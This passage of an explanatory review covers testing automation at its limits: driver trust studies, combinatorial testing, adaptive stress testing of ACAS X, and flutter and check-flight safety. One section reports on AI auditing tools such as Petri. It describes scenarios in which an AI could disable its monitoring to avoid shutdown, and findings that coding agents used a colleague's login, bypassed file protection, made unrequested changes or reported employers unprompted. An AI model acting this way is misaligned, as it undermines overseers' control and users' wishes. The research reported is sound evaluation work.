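| Detailed | Malfunction | 3.0 | 8.8 |
| Brief | Fog | 6.0 | 6.2 |
| Brief | Malfunction | 4.2 | 7.3 |

Trust fell by an average of 3.6 points after the car disengaged, whether the cause was fog or a malfunction. Overall, the fall was not statistically significant, but the later rise was, and every group ended up trusting the car at least as much as before it had disengaged. The detailed instructions had no reliable effect on trust. In 20 of the 56 drivers, trust rose after the drive on which they had to take over, perhaps because the car had warned them and they had taken over successfully.

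The fog makes these results hard to interpret as calibration. On the first drive, all the participants watched the car get through about a minute of fog without trouble. The fog groups then saw it fail in fog on the third drive. A well-calibrated driver would conclude that the car is unreliable in fog and think no worse of it in clear weather. But Lee asked only about trust in the automation as a whole, and there was no fog on the fourth drive. The recovery therefore shows that drivers were content with the car in clear conditions, but not whether they would have watched the road more closely the next time they drove into fog. Lee and See call this aspect of trust its specificity, meaning how much it applies to a particular component or situation instead of the whole machine.

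### The evacuation robot

One surprising result on witnessed failures comes from a mock fire staged by Georgia Tech researchers. *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* describes 42 volunteers, mostly students, who each followed a robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" to a conference room. A hidden researcher controlled it. For some volunteers, the robot first went into the wrong room and circled twice. For several others, it stopped moving and an experimenter said it had broken down. While each volunteer sat in the conference room with the door closed, the team filled the hallway outside with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. The robot then pointed the volunteer to an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked doorway they had come in through.

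Paul Robinette, who led the study, said that all the volunteers followed the robot however badly it had performed before the alarm. People questioned its directions only when it also made obvious mistakes during the emergency, and even then some followed it towards a dark room blocked by furniture. In terms of *D*, the volunteers relied on the robot as much after seeing it fail as after seeing it succeed.

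The researchers suggest that under time pressure the robot had become an authority figure, but other explanations are possible. The way back led through the smoke, so another exit may have looked sensible whoever recommended it. Some volunteers may also have thought that a robot that was bad at finding a conference room could still have reliable information about fire exits. Alan Wagner, one of the experimenters, nonetheless maintains in a 2024 talk, *Understanding Human-Robot Trust During Emergencies*, that people tend to rely on robots in emergencies when they should not.

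*Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?*, in The Christian Science Monitor, quotes the team's paper as concluding that robots in dangerous situations must either work perfectly or clearly show when they are malfunctioning. The team's own evidence casts doubt on the second option, because some volunteers followed the robot even after an experimenter had told them it was broken. A warning may need to come while people are deciding what to do.

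The same researchers had found nearly the opposite in computer simulations. *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2017) describes experiments in which people found their way through a virtual maze, as if evacuating a building, and chose whether to use a robot as a guide. An earlier report on this work (Robinette and Wagner, 2015) found that after the robot failed once, trust in it fell significantly in the second round. In the staged emergency, with artificial smoke and an alarm, people obeyed the robot even after seeing it err.

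This is a problem for teaching the limits of automation in a simulator, where trainees may behave sensibly partly because they are calm. The trust fall is somewhat reassuring, since most of its drivers swerved or braked even though nobody could be hurt. This suggests that a simulator can provoke a reflex. But following a guide out of a building is a slower decision and may depend more on whether people believe they are in danger.

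### When a single event carries too much weight

An operator who has just seen a dramatic failure may stop using a machine that has long been reliable. Research reviewed by Balfe and colleagues suggests that people who start with high expectations are especially prone to this. The reaction is sometimes justified, because a failure in routine work is strong evidence against a machine. The Ulm and Tsukuba results suggest that the loss of trust is often brief, at least when the failure does no harm. The greater worry in those experiments is that trust returned after a few minutes of easy driving, which gave almost no evidence about the conditions in which the car had failed.

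Attempts to repair trust can lead people to trust automation too much. Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2016), in *Timing is Key for Robot Trust Repair*, tested what happens when a robot apologises for a mistake, promises to do better or gives people further reasons to trust it. An apology does not improve a robot's navigation, so if it restores trust by itself, people will trust the robot more than its performance justifies. *Human-Aware Agentic Driving* (2026) raises the same concern about cars that converse with their drivers. A pleasant conversation after a bad manoeuvre could restore the driver's trust before the car drives any better. The paper recommends judging a repair by what people later choose to delegate, one capability at a time, as well as by their immediate reaction.

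Seeing automation succeed under strain carries the opposite risk. A driver who has watched the car get through fog once may stop supervising it in fog, as Lee's participants could have done after their first drive. The number of participants who said they trusted the car rose from 28 after the instructions to 47 after two successful drives, and dropped only to 43 when the car disengaged. Among Tesla owners, a lack of failures may not be the main cause of overreliance. *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) summarises 103 interviews in which some drivers had used the automation in unsafe places because they were inexperienced or unsure of its limits, while others had knowingly broken the rules for its use. Training might help the first group but is less likely to help the second, who already knew the rules.

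Telling people about the limits in advance has had mixed results. Lee cites two studies, by Hergeth and colleagues (2016) and by Beggiato and Krems (2013), in which this information lowered drivers' initial trust. In a third, by Victor and colleagues (2018), drivers trusted the automation too much even after a detailed description. Lower initial trust might be an improvement, or it might just be the case in the second row of the table above.

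People who see failures every day do adapt. The 2026 review of semi-autonomous vehicles also describes interviews with 26 safety drivers, who supervise automated cars during testing. They steered or braked in anticipation, took over early, and relied heavily on what colleagues told them about the system's weak points. Such caution is probably prudent when the software is defective.

Rail signallers come closer to what active exploration is meant to achieve. Balfe and colleagues observed experienced signallers in four British control centres, each for 90 minutes, as they supervised software that sets routes for trains. The software does not show which route it will choose next, so signallers have to know how it usually behaves. They rarely switch it off completely except in extreme disruption. More often they disable it over one section of track, or set a route themselves before the software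 can, and leave it to run the rest. This is an example of specific trust, which may be why understanding of the automation, rather than its reliability or competence, emerged as the strongest component of their trust. These signallers had far more experience of their system than participants in a 40-minute experiment can acquire. But they were observed at only one time, so the study does not show that seeing failures gave them their understanding.

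### Lessons that go out of date

An operator's knowledge of a machine's limits applies only to the version he learned on. Suppose a driver discovers in training that his car loses track of unmarked lanes in the rain, and the manufacturer then updates the software. The update may fix the problem, so that he keeps taking over unnecessarily. It may also introduce a fault on damp roads, where the car used to be reliable and he has stopped paying attention. The dashboard may look the same as before.

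A driver is unlikely to notice quickly that the automation's reliability has changed. *Difficulties in Perceiving and Understanding Robot Reliability Changes*, a 2024 paper, is about the trouble people have detecting such changes even while watching a robot repeat the same kind of task. Detecting them is harder for a driver, because the situations that would reveal a change may come up only a few times a year.

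Hoffman and his colleagues' proposal partly addresses this, since workers can explore a machine again whenever it changes. Drivers would repeat the relevant parts of their training after each significant update to the car, and would be told which of the limits they had learned about have moved. Miller's plan tests whether people remember their training after a month, but only for a car that stays the same. A further experiment could change the software between the two sessions and measure how long drivers keep relying on what they learned about the old version.

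## Choosing and searching for situations to test

Anyone who teaches drivers a car's limits, or tests the car again after an update, has to choose which situations to include, because there are always more than anyone can try. Suppose an evaluator describes a drive by ten conditions, such as rainfall, light, road surface and traffic, and gives each condition five levels. That makes 5¹⁰, or 9,765,625, combinations. At one minute per simulated drive, running them one after another would take more than 18 years. Running many at once on a large bank of computers would be faster, but an eleventh condition would multiply the work by five.

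The calculation also assumes that nothing changes during the drive. If the car ahead can brake, accelerate or hold its speed in each second, a 30-second drive has 3³⁰ versions, or about 200 trillion. According to *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026), nobody can enumerate every driving situation, so tests should instead cover all the essential scenarios in the design.

### Borders and combinations

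Software testers have long focused on the borders between ranges of input that a program should treat differently. A programmer who writes "less than" instead of "at most" makes a mistake that shows only at the exact border. For a lane-keeping assistant specified for rain up to 2.5 mm an hour, a boundary-value test would try 2.4, 2.5 and 2.6 mm. With ten conditions, an evaluator would need only 40 drives to test each one just inside and just outside both ends of its range, keeping the others at ordinary values.

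Boundary testing requires the tester to know where the borders are. According to *Automated Black-Box Boundary Value Detection* (2022), there is no clear and objective way to identify them, and experiments on how well the method works have been inconclusive. Borders are even harder to identify in learned software, because no specification lists a condition like Koopman's damp road as a border.

*Boundary Value Exploration for Software Analysis* (2020) proposes a method for finding borders in a program's behavior when its specification is incomplete or missing. The method measures how far apart inputs are and how far apart their outputs are, because two nearly identical inputs with very different outputs probably have a border between them. An evaluator could make a simulated road slightly wetter in each test and note where the steering changes abruptly. Someone would still have to judge each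 change, because some abrupt changes are correct, such as hard braking when an obstacle comes close.

Forty drives that vary one condition at a time will also miss any fault that needs two conditions at once. *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, from the American standards institute NIST, gives the example of a fault that appears only when altitude is zero and volume is below 2.2. Pairwise testing covers such faults by including every pair of values in at least one test. Ten conditions form 45 pairs, each with 25 combinations of levels, for a total of 1,125 combinations. Since a single drive covers 45 of them, a few dozen well-chosen drives are enough.

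NIST's studies from 1999 to 2004 found that one or two parameters caused most software failures, that progressively fewer failures needed three or more, and that few or none needed more than six. In one web server, about 70% of the failures needed at most two values and almost 90% needed at most three, so pairwise testing could have missed the other 30%. Covering every combination of values for any six conditions, with five values each, would take at least 15,625 (5⁶) drives. That minimum is under 0.2% of the drives needed to test every combination of all the conditions.

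Koopman's corner case of an icy road, a low sun, heavy traffic and a pedestrian in the roadway requires four conditions at once. If each has five levels, there are 625 possible combinations, so a pairwise suite of 40 drives has at best about a 6% chance of including this one.

The NIST figures come from conventional software, where a few explicit conditions in the code often trigger a fault. A neural network combines thousands of inputs at once, so there is less reason to expect its failures to depend on only a few of them. *TestifAI* (2026) notes that combination testing assumes failures depend on few inputs, and that existing uses of the method in deep learning produce varied tests but do not predict how combined disturbances will affect a system. Combination testing also covers only the levels chosen for each condition, so a suite that lists only "dry" and "wet" roads will never include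 a damp one, however many combinations it covers.

### The four areas of ISO 21448

ISO 21448 is a road-vehicle standard on hazards that arise when nothing has broken. Rabe, in *Bidirectional Traceability between Datasets and ODDs*, describes the standard's subject as performance limitations rather than faults. For example, a lane-keeping assistant's camera may work exactly as built but be unable to see through spray. The standard divides possible situations into four areas, according to whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them.

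| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | A dry road with clear markings | Water streaming down the windshield |
| Unknown | Confetti on the road after a parade, which does not affect the assistant | A tar seam that the assistant follows on damp roads, before anyone has noticed |

Engineers address known hazards by improving the software or restricting the operational design domain, then testing again until the remaining risk is acceptable. To find unknown hazards, evaluators drive on public roads, run random simulations or search deliberately for conditions that can initiate hazardous behaviour. *A Systematic Review of Edge Case Detection in Automated Driving* (Rahmani, Rieder and colleagues, 2024) uses the standard's term for these, "triggering conditions". Once someone discovers that the assistant follows tar seams, that situation becomes a known hazard. This is progress,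 although the car is no safer until engineers fix the problem.

Nobody can measure the unknown hazardous area directly. A team can only count how often it finds new triggering conditions, and estimating what remains is a separate statistical problem. The area can also grow without any change to the car. Rahmani and colleagues mention e-scooters, which counted as an edge case when they first appeared on the roads because they were new, though they did not stay rare for long.

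### Fault injection

A different standard, ISO 26262, covers broken parts, and testers investigate them with fault injection. In a simulator, they can intercept the signal between a sensor and the software to freeze the camera image, delay the radar by half a second or make the speedometer read zero. The Ballista robustness tests passed invalid values to operating system functions. Fault injection is particularly easy with an AI agent because a tool's output is usually text, which the tester can replace with an error message.

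The number of possible faults to test grows as quickly as the number of possible weather conditions. With 20 signals, five kinds of fault and 60 moments at which each could begin, there are 6,000 single faults to try and about 18 million pairs. Timing matters because a frozen camera image may do no harm on a straight road but may send the car off the road at the start of a bend.

### Measuring how well tests cover the borders

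A simple way to measure whether a test suite exercises an operational design domain is to list the domain's limits and count how many the tests have approached from both sides. *ODD boundary coverage* (Learnout, 2026) promotes a similar measure, meant to show whether tests exercise the limits, not just how many tests there are. The source is an announcement of a talk by the co-founder of a company that sells the tool, and it gives no results.

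Counting limits one at a time overstates how much a test suite covers, because some limits depend on each other, as when the top speed is lower in rain. Even a domain with ten independent ranges has 2¹⁰, or 1,024, corners, where every condition is at one end of its range. A suite could approach all 20 limits without testing any of these combinations.

A coverage score also depends on what it is measured against. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database* (2024) distinguishes between whether scenarios taken from recorded driving cover the relevant details of the operational design domain and whether they cover those in the recordings. Scenarios could reflect every detail of a year's recordings from Arizona and still contain no snow, even if the operational design domain includes it. The paper says 100% coverage is not always practical or necessary, and leaves suitable thresholds to later work.

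*Identifying and Explaining Safety-critical Scenarios for Autonomous Vehicles via Key Features* (2022) estimates the borders from the highest and lowest values in the test suite, so if the heaviest rain in the suite is 1 mm an hour, that becomes the border. The paper acknowledges this problem and suggests using absolute limits from operational design domains instead. When no written domain is available, Learnout's tool infers one from existing tests, which risks the same error.

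Rabe proposes formally defining the domain as a set of scenarios, each combining the car, other road users and the environment, and removing combinations that make no sense, such as a car crossing a motorway. Developers could then check whether they have enough data for each scenario. In a review of development methods, Rabe found that most research concentrates on training and verifying models, and much less on specifying the domain or managing the data.

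*A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving* (2025) describes the operating domain as a filter that restricts generated scenarios to relevant ones. This saves effort, but applying the filter strictly would exclude the tests outside the domain that ISO also calls for.

### Falsification

Coverage spreads tests across the possibilities, whereas automated search concentrates them where failure looks closest. Engineers call a search for violations of a rule "falsification". The tester first states the rule as a margin, such as

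margin = smallest distance to any obstacle during the drive − 2 metres.

A negative margin means a violation. The margin is more useful to the search than a pass/fail result because it shows which of two successful drives came closer to failing.

Suppose a car travelling at 14 m/s (about 50 km/h) detects a stationary obstacle, takes half a second to react and then brakes to a stop. The search can change the distance at which the car detects the obstacle and how hard the road surface allows the car to brake.

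| Drive | Detection distance | Braking | Closest distance | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 m | 7 m/s² | 19.0 m | 17.0 m |
| 2 | 40 m | 5 m/s² | 13.4 m | 11.4 m |
| 3 | 30 m | 5 m/s² | 3.4 m | 1.4 m |
| 4 | 28 m | 5 m/s² | 1.4 m | −0.6 m |

The search starts from an ordinary drive, changes an input, keeps the change if the margin falls, and repeats. In the fourth drive, the car breaks the rule but hits nothing. A student could find the violation for this simple car with a formula, but no such formula exists for real driving software, and the search can use only the inputs and the resulting margin.

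A search that accepts only improvements can get stuck, for example when every small change increases the safety margin but a large one would cause a crash. Simulated annealing, a standard method, avoids this by sometimes accepting a worse result, though less often as the search goes on. The safety rule also needs care, because a fixed minimum distance can prohibit passing a wall at 1.5 metres while parking but allow passing a cyclist at 2.1 metres and 100 km/h. Searching is harder still when a rule has no natural margin. An agent has either deleted a file or not, so the search has little to guide it until the deletion happens.

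*Adaptive Stress Testing* (Ritchie Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) compares falsification with formal verification. Formal verification can prove that a mathematical model of a system never violates a rule, but it works poorly on large systems, so engineers often simplify the model or check only part of the system. Falsification can handle much larger systems but generally cannot prove that there are no failures.

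### Finding the most likely path to failure

Searching only for the lowest margin tends to produce absurd accidents. For example, an oncoming car can always swerve across the road at the last moment and cause a crash that no driver could avoid. Adaptive stress testing, described by Lee and colleagues, instead searches for the most likely way a failure could happen.

The method treats everything random in the environment, such as a gust of wind or a pedestrian's next step, as a disturbance. At each step of the simulation, a reinforcement learning program, which learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can, chooses the disturbance. The goal is to

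maximise p(*x*₀ | *s*₀) × p(*x*₁ | *s*₁) × … × p(*x*ₙ₋₁ | *s*ₙ₋₁), subject to *s*ₙ ∈ *E*.

Here *s* is the state of the simulation at each step, *x* is the disturbance chosen at that step, *p* is the probability density of that disturbance in that state, and *E* is the set of states that count as failures.

The program receives log p(*x* | *s*) as its reward at each step. At the end, it receives a fixed bonus if a failure occurred, or a penalty equal to the miss distance if not. Adding log probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so among runs that end in failure, the most likely one earns the most reward. The miss distance guides the search towards failure, much as the margin does in falsification. The bonus must be large. Otherwise, the program would do best by choosing the most likely disturbances and never causing a failure.

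Suppose one collision requires a single event with a probability of 0.001 and another requires three events in a row, each with a probability of 0.2. The single event contributes ln 0.001, or −6.9, to the reward, and the three events contribute 3 × ln 0.2, or −4.8. The search favours the three fairly ordinary events because their combined probability is 0.008, eight times that of the single event.

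### The search applied to ACAS X

Lee and colleagues tested prototypes of ACAS X, an aircraft collision-avoidance system that the US Federal Aviation Administration was developing to replace an older system, TCAS. Both systems tell pilots to climb, descend or hold their vertical speed, typically 20 to 40 seconds before a possible collision. The failure they looked for was a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

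The simulated pilots obeyed every instruction, after a delay of five seconds for an initial one and three seconds for a later one. The search controlled what the pilots did when they were not following an instruction. The aviation authority had supplied the software only as a compiled program, so the search had no access to its internal state and instead chose the seeds for the simulator's random numbers. Replaying the same seeds returned the simulation to the same moment, from which the search could try a different continuation. The search recorded what it had tried as a tree and divided its effort between the most promising branches and those it had barely explored.

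The search found a near collision from 18 of 100 starting positions with two aircraft and 25 of 100 with three. Random simulation of two-aircraft encounters found none in the same computing time. The 18% is not a failure rate, because the starting positions were already likely to lead to trouble and the search was designed to produce near collisions. In almost six million two-aircraft encounters simulated without a search, a later ACAS X prototype had about 1.7 near collisions per 10,000, compared with 2.2 for TCAS. Estimating how often a particular failure would occur in real traffic requires a separate calculation.

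In one encounter, two aircraft crossed in altitude after the system issued its instructions but before the pilots reacted. The aircraft told to climb was by then the lower one, and it climbed towards the other. Most of the near collisions had several such causes. Some required sudden, aggressive manoeuvres that pilots rarely make. Lee and colleagues consider these even less likely than their model implied, because the simulator left out the earlier traffic alerts that would have warned the pilots.

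The most important finding came from the encounters with three aircraft. ACAS X coordinates aircraft in pairs, so that one climbs while the other descends. In rare cases, all three aircraft received conflicting messages, and the system told them all to follow the same climb rate. They drew closer together without gaining any vertical separation. The developers already knew of the problem and were working on it. In the terms of ISO 21448, the search rediscovered a known hazard. This is good evidence that the search can find real hazards, but it did not reduce the unknown area.

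Lee and colleagues also searched for encounters in which one system failed and the other did not, by running two simulators on the same random seeds. From 2,700 starting positions, they found 28 runs in which only ACAS X failed and 39 in which only TCAS failed. ACAS X alerts pilots later to avoid unnecessary warnings, which sometimes makes it perform worse when aircraft are climbing or descending fast. The same comparison could be used to test a car's software update, by searching for situations that the old version handled and the new one does not. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) extended adaptive stress testing to cars and reported that deep reinforcement learning found more likely failures than the tree search did, and found them more efficiently.

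### One AI model testing another

Evaluators can use one language model to create difficult situations for another. *Petri* (2025) introduced an open-source tool for this from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. A researcher writes a seed instruction, a short description of a situation in plain English. In one example, a hospital's AI system finds a memo saying that administrators will shut down systems that recommend expensive treatments, along with a settings file that would let it disable the monitoring. A model called the auditor invents the documents, simulates the tools and plays the user in a conversation with the target, the model under test. The auditor can roll the conversation back to try a different approach. A third model, the judge, scores the transcript on 36 dimensions, such as deception of the user.

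This resembles adaptive stress testing in several ways. Rolling back a conversation serves the same purpose as replaying random seeds, and the judge's scores help researchers see which situations come closest to a failure. But Petri has no equivalent of the probability p(*x* | *s*). It doesn't measure how often a hospital memo like this one would turn up, so it can't favor a common path to failure over a bizarre one. Anthropic therefore advises that the scores are useful mainly for comparing models and rarely in absolute terms.

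Anthropic first ran Petri on 14 models with 111 seed instructions. Five models took turns as auditor and judge, which produced 555 conversations and 2,775 sets of scores for each target. Some targets tried to report their simulated employer for wrongdoing, so the researchers varied the scenario to find out why. In one version, the company was dumping clean water into the ocean, which was harmless according to the documents. Models still sometimes tried to report it, though less often. Anthropic suggests that the models were partly responding to a familiar story pattern, in which secretive emails usually mean a crime.

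Auditor and judge models are themselves unreliable. Gemini 2.5 Pro, used as an auditor, mistook itself for the target about 10% of the time. GPT-5, used as a judge, gave several OpenAI models, including itself, lower misalignment ratings than other judges did. *Improving Petri scheming audits with environment blueprints* points out that the auditor by default improvises a different environment in each run, so repeats of the same scenario are not easy to compare. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) finds that the behavior an auditor elicits can depend on the context the auditor is given. In that paper's tests of compliance with harmful requests, GPT-5.6 refused to act as auditor so often that results could be reported only for the condition in which it had a real codebase.

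Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), released in January, added 70 seed instructions and a classifier that makes the auditor rewrite implausible moves before the target sees them. *Petri 2.0* also reports that the more realistic scenarios introduced opportunities for misbehaviour later and surrounded them with mundane material, and that some targets missed them. A low score could therefore mean either that the model had declined an opportunity to misbehave or that it had never noticed one. In May 2026, Anthropic released a third version and handed the project to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that others would regard the results as neutral. Neutrality is a reasonable concern when the tool compares its developer's models with those of competitors. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* now lists more than 170 seed instructions and 38 scoring dimensions.

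Evaluators have also begun to build tests from real material. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, measured how often a judge rated a Petri transcript as more realistic than a genuine transcript. The rate rose from 4.6% to 32.8% when the auditor had real codebases, tool definitions and system prompts. The models' rate of cheating on coding tasks did not change significantly.

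Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, start from recorded sessions between programmers and coding agents. They cut a session at a natural point, and an auditor continues it towards one of three prepared situations. Two are fault injections. In one, the agent's login details fail while a colleague's valid ones are in a nearby file, and in the other, the file that the agent needs to edit is read-only. In the third situation, the user only asks questions, so any change the agent makes goes beyond the request. A judge preferred these continuations to other real sessions 42% of the time, compared with 43% for the original sessions and 29% for scenarios that Petri built from scratch. The comparison with the originals used only ten sessions.

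Lim and Neo ran 900 of these audits on three models and found that scores varied more between situations than between models. On a scale from 1 to 10 for overstepping the user's wishes, each model's average score differed by 0.47 to 0.67 between its best and worst situations, while the models never differed by more than 0.43 within one situation. DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most likely to use the colleague's login, GPT-5.6 Terra to bypass the file protection, and Kimi K3 to make changes when the user had only asked a question. An evaluator who tested only one of these situations could have judged any of the three models the worst, depending on the situation.

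### What the scenario model leaves out

The main objection to automated search is that it can find only situations that its scenario model can represent. In the ACAS X work, for example, Lee and colleagues found near collisions caused by high turn rates with two aircraft but none with three, which they attribute to the simpler model that set up the three-aircraft encounters. Similarly, a search could have discovered that Koopman's perception system had trouble with yellow clothing only if clothing colour had been one of its inputs.

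Incident data can help because an accident can involve something nobody thought to put in the model. Anthropic recommends real incidents as a source of seed instructions. However, these data become available only after something has gone wrong, and outsiders often cannot get them. Lim and Neo note that Anthropic and OpenAI monitored internal use, which independent researchers cannot see, and found several cases of agents exceeding their instructions. This lack of access is one reason Lim and Neo built their tests from public sessions.

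Expert hazard analysis can anticipate a situation before it hurts anyone. For example, an engineer who knows how cameras work can predict trouble with low sun, though experts also miss some hazards. Rahmani and colleagues think research has largely overlooked such knowledge-driven methods, which they treat as a complement to methods that mine driving data.

Open-ended generation, in which a model invents the situations, may not escape the objection. A language model can describe almost any situation, but that does not make it likely to think of the right one. Anthropic found in 2025 that models were poor at inventing realistic scenarios from scratch, though good at producing variations on a human's idea. Newer models may well be better at this, but practitioners interviewed for *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) still wanted to know whether an AI scenario generator's suggestions were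 becoming repetitive and whether they reflected current attack techniques. The paper recommends that evaluators regularly test the auditing models as well as the targets.

The objection is therefore correct, but it applies to every method of choosing tests, including a person working from a list. It matters less when evaluators combine the methods. After a single incident involving yellow clothing, engineers know to add colour to the scenario model. The search can then try colour together with dusk, rain and distance, and may find failures that the incident did not reveal and the engineers would not have thought of.

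## Running the test without causing the accident

To learn whether a car will stop for a pedestrian in yellow clothing at dusk, an evaluator has to put something in front of the car. A simulation can't hurt anyone, but it may not reproduce the real camera's difficulty detecting yellow. A real pedestrian would provide the best evidence but might be killed. Most edge testing has this problem, because a test is most informative when nobody knows whether the system will work, and in those conditions it may well fail. Aviation has dealt with this problem for longer than the other fields, and its methods are the most developed.

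### Building up to the limit

Test pilots approach a dangerous condition in steps, a method they call build-up. Before each step, engineers predict how the aircraft will respond. The pilot flies a mild version of the test, the engineers compare the measurements with the prediction, and the pilot goes on to a harsher version only if the two agree. A disagreement stops the sequence even if the aircraft flew well, because the engineers have misunderstood something about the aircraft and their next prediction depends on the same understanding.

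The plan also needs abort criteria, measurable conditions for stopping that the team sets in advance. A crew in the middle of a test usually wants to finish it and is in a poor position to judge when to stop. *Experimental and Engineering Test Operations*, a set of rules for test flights, lists abort criteria as the first topic of the preflight briefing, ahead of the weather and the crew's duties. A safety margin separates the harshest planned test from the predicted limit. The crew also needs a means of recovery that does not depend on the system under test, such as enough height to regain control if the system fails. The FAA similarly requires its staff to identify the hazards of each certification flight test, estimate how probable they are, and work out mitigations and emergency procedures.

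Flutter testing shows both how build-up works and how it can fail. Flutter is an unstable vibration that airflow can set off in a wing or tail, often breaking the structure. According to *A Historical Overview of Flight Flutter Testing* (Kehoe, 1995), engineers first analyse a design for flutter, then often check the analysis with wind-tunnel models and by vibrating the aircraft on the ground. In the flight tests that follow, the crew shakes the structure at each speed, and engineers measure its damping, or how quickly the vibration dies away.

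Engineers express damping as a percentage of the amount that would just prevent any oscillation. If the damping is ζ, each swing is about e^(−2πζ) times as large as the one before. With 6% damping, each swing is about 31% smaller than the last, and with 3% it is about 17% smaller. At zero damping, the vibration never dies away, and below zero it grows.

Suppose a team measures damping of 6% at 300 knots, 4.5% at 330 and 3% at 360. Damping has fallen by 0.05 percentage points per knot, so a straight line through the results is

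damping (%) = 6 − 0.05 × (speed − 300),

which reaches zero at 420 knots. Tech Briefs describes a customary margin of 15% from the point where damping trends suggest that flutter may be near. Fifteen per cent below 420 is 357 knots, so a cautious team would already have stopped. A bolder one might fly next at 390 knots, where the line predicts damping of 1.5%.

But many other curves pass through the same three points. Subtracting *k* × (speed − 300) × (speed − 330) × (speed − 360) from the straight line gives one such curve for each value of *k*. The extra term is zero at all three speeds already flown, so any value of *k* fits those tests equally well. If *k* is 0.0000444, flutter begins at 375 knots.

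| Speed (knots) | Damping on the straight line | Damping with an abrupt onset |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| 330 | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| 360 | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 365 | 2.75% | 2.2% |
| 370 | 2.5% | 1.3% |
| 375 | 2.25% | 0% |
| 390 | 1.5% | −5.7% |

With damping of −5.7%, each swing is about 43% larger than the last. If the wing swings five times a second, the vibration becomes about 36 times as large in two seconds, probably before the pilot can slow down. A team advancing five knots at a time would have a better chance of stopping before flutter began. It might overlook the small discrepancy at 365 knots, but at 370, five knots short of flutter, the damping would be only half what the team had predicted, and it should stop there.

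Real aircraft can behave like the last column. Kehoe warns that a change of only a few knots can take an aircraft from stable to unstable, and that engineers cannot accurately extrapolate damping trends to higher speeds. *Flight flutter testing using pulse techniques* describes one case in which extrapolation predicted flutter and another in which no valid extrapolation was possible. A mathematical model can help engineers choose the next speed, and Tech Briefs reports on a NASA tool that combined a model with flight data to do this. *A Co-Kriging-Based Flutter Boundary Prediction Method* (Chao, Wu and Yang, 2026) still describes damping extrapolation as the most common approach.

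A test can also miss a danger because it doesn't push the system hard enough. In a 1950s test that Kehoe recounts, a crew excited a tail fin with sharp rudder movements and saw no flutter, but the movements were too weak. Small rockets, which shook the fin harder, then set off flutter at a speed five knots lower.

Building up from mild tests to harsher ones works only if the mild results help predict the harsher ones, and with learned software they often don't. In Koopman's example, a car copes with dry and wet roads but fails on a damp one, so evaluators cannot order the tests from mild to harsh by how wet the road is. They can still increase the possible consequences gradually, by driving the car at walking pace towards a foam dummy before they try anything faster or harder.

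### The check that killed seven people

In November 2008, XL Airways Germany was about to return a leased Airbus A320 to its owner, Air New Zealand, and the lease required a flight to check the aircraft's systems. According to *Information Sheet I* from the BEA, the French accident investigation agency, two XL pilots were at the controls of flight 888T. An Air New Zealand pilot sat behind them, and three of that airline's engineers and one from New Zealand's aviation authority were also aboard.

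One item was a check of the protections against flying too slowly. As an aircraft slows, it has to meet the air at a steeper angle to stay up, and beyond a certain angle its wings stall. The A320's computers normally prevent this by adding thrust and limiting how far the pilot can raise the nose. To check these protections, a pilot slows the aircraft until they activate.

Three days before the flight, workers rinsed dust off the aircraft without protecting its angle-of-attack sensors. Water entered two of the three sensors and froze at about 32,000 feet, jamming both at nearly the same reading, so the protections could no longer work. According to the BEA findings reproduced in Albright (2016), the aircraft's monitoring gave the crew no warning.

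An air traffic controller refused the crew's first request for a manoeuvre because their flight plan did not allow for it, and the crew began to improvise. The Air New Zealand pilot said that the low-speed check should be done at 14,000 feet. During the approach to Perpignan, the captain postponed it and said they might skip it. Then the aircraft came out below the clouds, and he began the check at about 4,000 feet.

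He levelled off at 3,000 feet, let the speed fall and pulled back on the stick, expecting the computers to intervene. At 99 knots, the third sensor set off the stall warning. The captain applied full thrust and tried to lower the nose. By then the automatic trim had moved the tailplane fully nose-up, and the extra thrust raised the nose further. The aircraft pitched up, lost almost all its speed and fell into the sea about a minute after the first warning, killing all seven people on board.

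The crew's programme listed minimum speeds for the aircraft's weight, but nobody read them out, so the crew had no working prediction of when the protection should activate. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, which summarises the BEA's final report, the captain asked for the speeds and the Air New Zealand pilot told him just to continue until the protection activated. The jammed sensors had also made the limits on the captain's display too low. If the crew had compared the display with the printed figures, they would probably have found the fault while still flying at a safe speed.

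The pilots had not agreed on an abort criterion either. The aircraft slowed to 107 knots, the minimum speed in the BEA's account, seven seconds before the stall warning, so a rule to stop at that speed would have started the recovery seven seconds earlier. They also had no safety margin, because they flew the check below 10,000 feet, where Airbus's manual forbids it. The recovery depended on the flight-control computers, which switched to a mode without automatic trim while the captain was struggling for control. A message to trim by hand appeared, but none of the pilots reacted.

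Airbus performs these checks with a qualified test pilot and a test engineer aboard. Air New Zealand had taken its programme of checks from the Airbus manual, but the XL pilots had no specific training for it. The Air New Zealand pilot had practised in a simulator twice but had never made such a flight. According to the final report, a crew "must anticipate the incorrect functioning of the system under test". David and Sartorius (2011), who investigated the accident for the BEA, write in *Hands across the sea* that this crew was "demonstrating - rather than checking" the protections. Someone demonstrating a system expects it to work and so has less reason to prepare for its failure.

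The danger on flight 888T provided no extra information, because the same check at 14,000 feet would have exposed the same fault and left the crew 11,000 feet more in which to recover. Two years after the flight, the European regulator issued a safety bulletin on check flights of this kind.

### From the simulator to the street

Developers of automated cars also build up in stages, mainly by increasing how much harm a failure could do. They run a situation in simulation, then on a closed track with dummies and trained staff, and then on public roads with an operator ready to take over. At each stage, they should predict what the car will do at the next one and go back if it does something else. How well a simulator predicts behaviour on the road is a separate problem. Only the last stage puts members of the public at risk, and their safety then depends heavily on the operator.

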